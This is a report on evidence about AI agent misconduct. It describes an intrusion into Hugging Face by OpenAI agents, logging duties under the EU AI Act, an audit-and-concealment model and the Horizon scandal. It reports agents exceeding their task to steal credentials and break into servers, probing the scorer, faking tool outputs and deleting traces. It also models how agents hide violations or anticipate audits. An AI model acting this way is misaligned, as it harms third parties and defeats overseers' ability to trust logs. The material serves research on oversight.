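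The transcripts include the agents' reasoning, so they are the main evidence of motive. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the scorer, the program that would judge their work. Agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them alerted one.

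The transcripts don't record when each action happened. The investigators estimated these times from moments when an agent had looked up the time, assuming that the steps in between were evenly spaced. To test the method, they hid about 139,000 known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time, and 99.8% were within five minutes. But known times tend to cluster, and where there are few of them an estimate could be hours off.

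Most transcripts are also missing a small part of the agent's activity, often because its container (the isolated environment it ran in) was reset, erasing recent entries. At least 96 transcripts contain tool calls that did not match what ran. As far as the investigators could tell, all of these were small and obvious tests.

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on that model. Wijk and colleagues didn't notice the model lying to them, but they aren't confident they would have noticed. It did make mistakes, such as a summary that didn't make clear that an agent had given a malicious code change an innocent description. The findings about motive therefore need more caution than the transcripts alone would call for.

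### The message board

The board is partly a self-report, since an agent could post anything. But OpenAI's package server stored each message with a timestamp, which is evidence that some agent posted it. OpenAI copied the server's contents on 20 July. Of about 20 million files and directories, 1.2 million had names beginning with the two letters that the agents used to mark messages. The agents split each file they posted into many pieces, so these entries amounted to about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. The investigators analyzed only the marked entries, but they also checked the rest with help from an OpenAI researcher and found nothing that looked like deliberate communication.

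The board shows how the agents divided up work and passed on stolen credentials. The investigators estimate that by the afternoon of 11 July, about 60% of the messages and files concerned the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI estimates that the board held at least 95% of the messages that agents exchanged through the package server. Some agents also communicated elsewhere, for example through files on outside services.

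The board was weaker evidence of who had written a message, because any agent could post under any name. On 13 July, one agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another. Some agents then began to sign their messages, but they signed only 429 by the end of the day, and at least one agent acted on a signature without checking it. The investigators could still usually identify the author by finding the transcript that contained the action that posted the message.

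The investigators think it unlikely that agents materially altered the board before OpenAI copied it. They saw agents try to edit or delete messages, but none succeeded, and the agents had little reason to do it. The investigators couldn't rule it out, because by 19 July, the day before OpenAI made the copy, agents had administrator rights over machines that ran the package server, and the investigators had no transcripts from that period.

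An earlier board is missing from the evidence. Agents had taken control of the previous package server in late June, and OpenAI replaced it on 6 July. OpenAI reports that it preserved the old server's storage, but the investigators saw only one transcript from before the replacement.

### Tracing 100 messages

The investigators could use the board to estimate how much was missing from the transcripts. Some agent must have posted each message, so a complete set of transcripts would contain the action that posted it.

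The investigators first tried this on their second visit, with the 285 transcripts. In a random sample of 100 messages, 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and they traced only three of those to the transcripts. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. It then repeated the test with 2,000 random messages, of which about 300 were clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of those. Allowing for matches the search had missed, OpenAI estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. Without this comparison, the investigators might have mistaken a minority of the attack for most of it. OpenAI invited them back to examine the larger set.

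For that set, they drew a new sample of 100 messages from 7 to 13 July, leaving out file pieces. An AI agent searched every transcript for the author of each message and the exact action that posted it.

| What the search found | Messages |
|---|---|
| The agent and the action | 93 |
| The agent, but its transcript ends before the message | 3 |
| The agent, but a reset had erased the action | 2 |
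| The agent, but not the action, for no known reason | 1 |
| A script that an agent had written, but not the moment it posted the message | 1 |
| No agent | 1 |

These rows add up to 101, but the report's text gives six messages for the four middle rows, not seven, so the investigators probably counted one message twice. The two messages lost from the transcript in resets came from a single agent, which later saw them on the board but did not remember sending them.

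Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts contain a little over 90% of it. These estimates are reasonable, but with 93 successes in a sample of 100, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 97%. A separate estimate, that resets erased 3–4% of the agents' activity, is consistent with these figures.

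The test measures coverage of the board only. If an agent attacked Hugging Face without posting anything, or deleted its messages before OpenAI made the copy, sampling the board could not reveal the gap. To test coverage of the attack, someone would have to start from Hugging Face's records and look for each action in the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues instead relied on timelines from Hugging Face and OpenAI for some of the attack's technical details.

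### Hugging Face's reconstruction

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events, which the company analysed before it knew who had attacked it. The company first tried commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It then ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log inside the company.

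A fuller timeline followed on 27 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the daily counts, which total about 17,600 actions and peak at 7,677 on 11 July. The timeline dates 3,779 of them to 9 July, two days before any agent entered Hugging Face's production systems. Those actions must have taken place elsewhere, most likely in an outside code sandbox that agents had taken over that morning and later used as a base for the attack.

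The reconstruction established which systems and credentials the agents had reached, and it separated real damage from decoy activity. It also gave some evidence of the agents' behavior. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed, and that a Hugging Face employee who worked on the timeline noticed that every destructive cloud command was set to run only as a simulation. That suggests caution, but it doesn't explain the agents' goals.

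Hugging Face also could not tell from its log whose agents they were. On 16 July it did not know which model had powered them, or whether it was a hosted model with its safeguards defeated or an open-weight one. The two companies worked out whose agents they were by comparing evidence. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and in its own investigation it had found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's package server.

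Hugging Face did not run the agents, so it had no reason to protect OpenAI, but it did have an interest in how serious the break-in looked. Its statement that it found no tampering with public models, for example, rests on its own checks. Agents also gained full control of at least one production server, so they could have altered any log kept only there.

### Traces on public websites

The agents also left evidence on websites that neither company controlled. They had broken scripts and data into fragments and stored them in public short links, each leading to the next. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published on 25 September 2026, describes how outside researchers reassembled the fragments. Three of the researchers run a startup called Parse, and on 11 September they learned that OpenAI's agents had tried to use its product in June. They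 went looking for other traces, scanning millions of links from the period of the attack, and recovered more than 80,000 scripts and other pieces of data.

The researchers selected this material, and neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face decided what they could read. Before publishing it, they removed credentials, personal data and details of Hugging Face's systems, partly at Hugging Face's request. They also withheld anything they had not decoded. Readers can examine the published data directly, but not OpenAI's full transcripts.

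Hugging Face confirmed that the recovered material matched its own findings. It hadn't known about this list of links, which had stayed online for more than two months, but said the contents duplicated material it already had. If so, the search found a new copy of the evidence but no gap in Hugging Face's record. That conclusion depends on Hugging Face's word, because the researchers compared their findings with its statements and not with its full log.

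A recovered script shows what an agent prepared, but not whether the script ran or worked. It also lacks the agent's reasoning, which may explain why two accounts of concealment seem to conflict. *Swarm traces* reports that agents tried to delete evidence of their exploits, while Wijk and colleagues found that agents rarely reasoned about hiding from people. A script that deletes an agent's files would look much the same whether the agent meant to deceive an automated check or to tidy up.

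### Where the records agree

The accounts by OpenAI and by Wijk and colleagues give nearly the same times for the main steps of the attack (all in UTC):

| Event | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials | About 09:40, 10 July | 09:41 |
| A Hugging Face server returns confidential data | About 04:40, 11 July | 04:38 |
| An agent runs a command on a Hugging Face server | About 16:00, 11 July | 16:07 |

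This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both accounts draw on OpenAI's records. The investigators also used OpenAI's timeline for some details, and OpenAI's report drew on the investigators' work.

The date the attack ended is better supported. Hugging Face reports that it cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and OpenAI's transcripts show that some agents noticed their credentials had stopped working. Each company wrote its own record, so the two would agree on a false date only by coincidence or collusion.

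For other events, OpenAI's account is the only one. Wijk and colleagues did not examine the events of 19 July, when agents broke into more of OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its key findings, but the underlying records are its own. Most of what it reports about May and June also relies on its own records, although Parse's discovery provides some outside evidence that its agents were misusing other companies' services by then.

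### Did the agents falsify OpenAI's logs?

OpenAI acknowledges that its models sometimes tried to tamper with their logs to deceive automated graders, but says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". On the same day, Wijk and colleagues reported that agents had altered tool outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them.

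This finding doesn't quite prove the statement in OpenAI's report false. Both could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors read different logs from the ones the investigators received, or if OpenAI meant only changes to entries already in the log, since the investigators found no successful change of that kind by 13 July. But the investigators suspect that a grading model would have used transcripts like theirs, in which case it would have read the false outputs too. Because OpenAI doesn't specify which logs it means, its statement is at best misleading. The investigators' finding is better supported because it rests on particular transcripts. The check that the agents had tried to get past didn't exist, since OpenAI's version of ExploitGym did not use a model to read their transcripts.

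A broader objection is that nothing protected the integrity of the evidence, so nobody can verify that the transcripts were complete and unchanged, or that the commands in them were the ones that ran. The premise appears to be right, since neither report mentions a hash chain, signature or outside timestamp on the transcripts or on the copy of the board. OpenAI assured the investigators that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw no sign otherwise, but they concede that they can't rule out missing activity, altered messages or subtler false tool calls.

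Some of the account could still be checked. The 100 sampled messages provided a check on the transcripts' coverage, and OpenAI retrieved 20 exact times that broadly confirmed the investigators' estimates. Hugging Face's records and the public traces, which came from outside OpenAI, also supported parts of the story. These checks don't prove the main account, but they make it hard to believe that it is wrong.

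A seal on the transcripts would not have exposed the false tool outputs. Hugging Face's logs could expose them for commands that reached its servers, but for commands that ran only on OpenAI's machines, the investigators would have needed a recorder there that the agents could not reach.

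## Legal duties, incentives and the cost of a second record

OpenAI chose to let outside investigators read transcripts of the Hugging Face intrusion, and it selected the transcripts itself. The European Union's AI Act will soon require companies to keep logs for some AI systems, but it doesn't require a second record. A company may have both good and bad reasons for not keeping one.

### What the AI Act requires

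The Act's logging rules cover only systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists uses such as recruitment, credit assessment and border control, and Annex I concerns AI built into regulated products such as medical devices and vehicles. An agent that screens job applicants would normally fall under Annex III. The document agent in Zhao's example probably falls under neither, so the Act would not require the firm to keep a log of its emails.

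The duties fall on providers and deployers. Under the Act, a provider develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work, so the deployer is usually the operator.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider, when it designs the system | The system can record events automatically | The system's lifetime |
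| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs the system generates, if they are under its control | As long as suits the system's purpose, and at least six months |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs the system generates, if they are under its control | The same |

Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the six-month minimum. Banks and other financial institutions keep these logs as part of the records that financial law already requires. Under the condition about control, a vendor may have no logs to keep if an employer runs the vendor's recruitment agent on its own servers. The employer's copy may then be the only one.

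None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the high-risk rules. The rules for Annex III uses now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for Annex I products start on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. According to *Digital omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm Cobalt, the technical standards and official guidelines that companies need were not ready. ComplexDiscovery (2026) points out that lawsuits and investigations can still arise before these dates.

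Article 12 requires that a system "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)". The events must help to identify risks and to monitor the system in use. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, the article also lists minimum contents, including the time of each use and the people who verified a match. Even there, it does not specify who should write the log. Zhao also criticises the article for requiring recording without specifying which records would settle a claim or who should write them.

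An AI system whose harness writes the only log could comply with Articles 19 and 26(6) of the EU AI Act. These articles cover logs that the system itself generates, so on a plain reading they don't require anyone to keep a separate mail gateway's log, which could reveal entries missing from the harness's log.

The wording of Article 12 doesn't require records that a stranger can check without trusting the operator, but *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a post on a European Commission forum, argues that the Act does. Such a requirement would be sensible. The post proposes signed, numbered receipts, so that an auditor who finds receipts 0 and 2 knows that receipt 1 is missing. This exposes a deleted receipt, but not an email for which the harness never issued a receipt.

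Neely (2026), in *An agent's account of what it did is not a record*, reports that an Australian parliamentary committee recommended in November 2026 that the law be able to hold people and companies accountable for tasks their agents carry out. Neely concludes that the quality of the records becomes the company's problem, because nobody can sue the agent.

### What the draft standards add

Technical standards could fill the gap in Article 12, but the main candidates are unfinished.

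| Document | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AIMS (IETF) | Identity, authorization and audit records for agents | Working-group draft in September 2026 |
| AI 300-1 (NIST) | Public documentation of datasets and models | Initial public draft, July 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging by AI systems | Final-draft ballot opened on 28 August 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 (CEN-CENELEC) | Logging, for use with the AI Act | Under approval on 29 September 2026 |

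AIMS, the draft whose minimum audit fields omit an email's recipient, is the most specific about agents. It requires tamper-evident audit records that let someone reconstruct what an agent did and under what authority. It also states that a confirmation in the agent's own interface counts as authorization only if it is tied to a grant from the authorization server. But it leaves each deployment to write its own policy and decide what counts as compliance, and implementing it does not by itself create a legal duty.

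NIST's draft leaves whole AI systems to future work, so it has no field for an approval step between a model and its tools. The European standard could matter more in practice, because once the EU formally adopts a standard for this purpose, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act.

Zhao proposes that guidance should name a second writer for every class of consequential action, and that operators should regularly reconcile the two records. Kühlewind and Birkholz's architecture, an individual draft, partly does this by having services keep their own records, but neither proposal is binding.

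### Why more audits can mean better hiding

Companies keep logs partly to deter misconduct, since an agent that expects an audit has a reason to behave. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) examines when this works if the agent can tamper with the evidence. In the paper's model, the company that trains an agent audits it at random and sets the penalty for violations as part of the training objective. The agent can take an authorized or an unauthorized action, and if it takes the unauthorized one, it also decides how much effort to put into hiding it.

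A simplified version shows the mechanism. Let g be what the agent gains from a violation, compared with behaving properly. Concealment of level c costs the agent k(c). The company audits with probability a, an audit finds the violation with probability d(c), and the penalty is s. The agent's payoff from the violation is:

g − k(c) − a × s × d(c)

The agent picks the level of concealment that maximizes this, and commits the violation if the maximum is above zero. Suppose the penalty is 10 and an audit finds an unconcealed violation 90% of the time. At a cost of 2, the agent can hide the violation and cut that chance to 20%.

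| | Company audits 20% of runs | Company audits 50% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of an open violation | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| Expected cost of a hidden violation | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Agent that would gain 2.5 | Violates openly | Behaves |
| Agent that would gain 4 | Violates openly | Violates and hides it |
| Chance that the company catches a given violation | 18% | 10% |

The extra audits deter the first agent. The second agent still finds the violation worthwhile and now finds it worth concealing, so the company catches it less often than before. Someone who looked only at the falling number of detected violations might conclude that the problem had nearly gone away.

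The increase in concealment doesn't depend on these invented numbers. Let c1 be an agent's best choice at audit rate a1, and c2 its best choice at a higher rate, a2. Each must be the cheapest option at its own rate:

- k(c1) + a1 × s × d(c1) ≤ k(c2) + a1 × s × d(c2)
- k(c2) + a2 × s × d(c2) ≤ k(c1) + a2 × s × d(c1)

Adding the two lines cancels the costs of concealment and leaves (a2 − a1) × s × (d(c2) − d(c1)) ≤ 0. Since a2 is larger than a1 and the penalty s is positive, d(c2) can't be larger than d(c1). An audit is therefore no more likely to find the violation than before. The overall chance of catching it, a × d(c), may rise or fall, depending on how much the agent's concealment reduces detection.

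#### If the agent cannot erase the evidence

To deter an agent, the company has to make every level of concealment unprofitable, which requires an audit rate of at least (g − k(c)) / (s × d(c)) for each level. For the agent that would gain 4, the hidden violation requires the higher rate, (4 − 2) / (10 × 0.2) = 1, so the company would have to audit every run.

But the company writes the training objective and can raise the penalty. With a penalty of 1,000, auditing 1% of runs is enough. Employers can't set such a large penalty for people, who have limited wealth and can refuse a job with ruinous fines.

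This works only because an audit still has a 20% chance of finding a hidden violation. If the agent could erase all the evidence for the same cost of 2, d(c) would be zero and the agent would keep a profit of 2 at any audit rate and any penalty. A log the agent can't write to is therefore valuable even if audits are rare. Without one, the company has to make concealment more expensive or violations less attractive.

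Gans and Holden add that the agent must not be able to find out in advance whether the company will audit it. In the simplified version, if the agent can learn this at a cost of r and violates only when no audit is coming, its expected gain is (1 − a) × g − r, which doesn't depend on the penalty. With a gain of 4 and a cost of 1, the company would have to audit at least 75% of runs to make this strategy unprofitable. The strategy is most effective against rare audits with severe penalties.

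#### What the model implies for the Hugging Face intrusion

Gans and Holden conclude that the evidence of the main violation survived the agents' observed attempts to alter it. They blame the cheating on the penalty and the timing of the check. Most tasks the agents discussed on their message board had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Stopping earned nothing, and the worst outcome the agents expected was disqualification, which also earned nothing, so they had little to lose by cheating. OpenAI had also fixed the grader in advance, so the agents could gain by finding out how it worked.

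On this account, a better recorder might have helped the investigators but would not have deterred the agents. Giving the agents credit for stopping might have deterred them. In the simplified example, a reward of 3 for admitting that a task can't be done cuts the gain from cheating from 4 to 1. That gain is smaller than what the agent loses by hiding the cheating, so the agent does better by admitting the task can't be done, even if it can erase everything.

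In *Fixed or just hidden?*, Hochberg (2026) reaches a similar result with a different model. Penalties on detected cheating replace open cheating with hidden cheating whenever hiding is less of a burden than the penalty it avoids and still yields more than honest work. Rewarding honest reports of failure doesn't always have this effect.

Both papers derive what an agent would do if it weighed rewards and penalties this way, which actual agents may not do. Gans and Holden caution that a stated penalty may not change which action an agent prefers, and that an agent may lose nothing by hiding if it uses the company's resources to do so.

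They also note that the mechanisms apply to people. An operator that expects a heavy fine for anything its log reveals has a reason to log less, or to send awkward actions by an unlogged route. It can then produce a tidy log and ask others to accept it.

### When a court presumes the record is right

From 1999, British Post Office branches used Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a cash shortfall at a branch, the Post Office usually held the subpostmaster who ran it responsible. The Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 people between 1999 and 2015, mostly for theft or false accounting. It was the alleged victim, the investigator and the prosecutor, and its supplier kept the records.

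English law had once required more of such evidence. Under a 1984 act, a party relying on a computer record in a criminal case had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the rule, and Parliament repealed it in 1999. Courts then returned to an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise.

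In theory, a subpostmaster needed only to raise a real doubt, but the evidence for one was in Fujitsu's error logs and transaction data, which the subpostmaster couldn't inspect. Someone with only the branch's Horizon terminal could say that the figures were wrong but couldn't explain why.

Horizon's figures were sometimes wrong. A fault discovered at Dalmellington in Scotland made the system record one £8,000 cash transfer four times, which made the branch appear £24,000 short. In an agent's log, three of those entries would be called fabrications, although nobody intended them. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs had caused false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and an act of Parliament quashed hundreds more in 2024.

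The presumption was not the only cause. The Court of Appeal put great weight on the Post Office's failure to investigate Horizon's reliability and to disclose what it knew. A different rule of evidence would have helped only if the courts had also enforced disclosure. One reason for repealing the old rule was that it made parties prove that ordinary machines were reliable even when nobody seriously doubted it.

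The Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on changing the presumption in January 2025. It suggested excluding routine material such as text messages, photographs and breath tests, and focusing on software-generated evidence. The presumption was still in force when the call closed in April 2025.

An agent's log would belong in the second group. Suppose the log had no entry for the fourth email, and Zhao's firm therefore accused an employee of sending it. If a court presumed the log reliable, the employee would have to find a flaw in a harness that only the firm could examine. Horizon is a good reason not to presume an operator's log reliable in a case against someone who had no part in keeping it.

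### Who should bear the doubt

Zhao's auditor can answer "undecidable" and identify the missing record. A court, however, has to decide who loses, and Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when a record doesn't show what happened.

In civil cases, whoever brings the claim usually has to prove it. If the firm's client sues over the fourth email and can't show that the agent sent it, the client loses. The firm then benefits from having let its staff and an agent share an account. TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, describes a smaller case, in which a customer's gym reservation vanished. Australian privacy law gave the customer a right to see any personal data the gym held, but didn't require the gym to keep a record of the cancellation. TinyFish argues that a missing record tends to harm the person who needs it, who is usually the one least able to have produced it.

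One alternative is to hold a missing record against the party that should have kept it. In an English case from 1722, a jeweller refused to return a stone to the chimney sweep's boy who had found it. The court told the jury to assume the stone was of the finest quality unless the jeweller produced it. The EU's 2024 directive on product liability, which covers software, has a similar rule for products marketed after 9 December 2026. If a company fails to disclose evidence that a court has ordered it to produce, the court presumes the product was defective. But the directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, so it wouldn't help a client whose confidential document went to a newspaper.

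Not every gap should count as proof of a violation. The authorization server in Zhao's example seems to have lost its hour of records by accident, during a storage migration. A rule that punished every such loss would also push operators to keep everything indefinitely, which has drawbacks for the people whose data they hold.

It seems fairer to look at who could have kept the record at reasonable cost and knew it might matter. For the fourth email, that is the firm, which could have given the agent its own account or had the gateway log the connecting program. Any doubt should therefore count against the firm in the client's lawsuit. It should also count against the firm if it disciplines an employee over the same email, because the employee didn't set up the account or the logs. Surapani and colleagues want people to be able to contest what an agent did with their authority, and that right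 is worth little if an operator can win by keeping no record.

### The case against a second record

Keeping a second record creates another copy of the data in it. The firm's agent handles legal documents, so a gateway that stored every attachment would hold the firm's most sensitive files in one place, outside the control of the team that normally guards them. Logs can also contain passwords and access keys, as Hugging Face's did. If an outside company keeps the record, the firm has to trust that company's employees and servers, and the company takes on duties under data-protection law.

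Matching records across services also creates a risk, because anyone who obtained several services' logs could use the correlation identifiers to piece together what a person reads, buys and writes.

The overhead was small in the tests by Dai and colleagues, but outages are a more serious problem. If an agent must stop whenever its recorder is down, and the recorder works 99.9% of the time, the agent will be stopped for nearly nine hours a year. Requiring two such recorders that fail at different times would roughly double the downtime.

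#### Storing hashes instead of content

The gateway can store a hash of each attachment and leave the document with the firm. In a dispute, the firm produces the document and the auditor checks it against the hash. If the law requires the firm to delete a document, the firm can do so without breaking the hash chain.

The auditor then depends on someone having kept the document. If the firm destroys every copy, the hash shows only that the agent sent some file. An auditor also can't search hashes for a client's name, and a file that someone has opened and saved again may no longer match the recorded hash.

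Hashes protect short or predictable values poorly. There are only a million possible payments between one cent and $10,000, so anyone with the hash of an amount could find the amount in seconds by hashing them all. Adding a long random number to each value before hashing prevents this, but the auditor then also needs that number, and whoever holds it can refuse to provide it. Encrypting each entry with its own key, as Schneier and Kelsey did, keeps the content available for an audit, but someone must then protect the keys.

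#### Limiting fields, access and retention

Zhao recommends that the second record keep only the fields that the decision rule needs. For the firm's approval policy, these might be the recipient, the attachment's hash, the time, the grant and the connecting program. The rule doesn't need the email's text. But the firm has to choose the fields before it knows what the dispute will be about. If a client later complained that the agent had revealed a secret in the body of an email, this record wouldn't show whether it had. Nian and colleagues likewise treat an assessment as undecidable if a required field is missing.

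Access rules can reduce the risk of tracking. The firm could give each service a different identifier for the same request and have a depositary keep the table that links them, to be opened only for an agreed audit. An intruder with the logs of two services could then no longer match them by identifier. But the auditor would depend on the depositary, and would have to go back to matching by account and time if the table were lost. Access rules can also be misused. An operator that decides who may read the second record can shut out the person the record was meant to help, so the agreement should give the client or a court a way to demand access.

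Deleting records after a fixed period limits how much a thief or a curious employee can find. It also removes evidence that late claims would need. The AI Act's minimum retention period is six months, whereas someone in England usually has six years to sue for breach of contract. An operator could keep hashes for longer than content and suspend deletion once it learns of a dispute. That protects people who complain early, but someone who discovers the harm after a year may find that the content has been deleted and there is nothing to compare the hash with.

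To handle outages, the firm could run two recorders and let the agent continue as long as either works. If their failures were unrelated and each worked 99.9% of the time, both would be down at once for only about half a minute a year. However, the firm would have one more copy of the data to protect. A cheaper option is to let the harness store entries on its own disk and send them when the recorder returns, though during the outage only the agent's side would again be writing the record.
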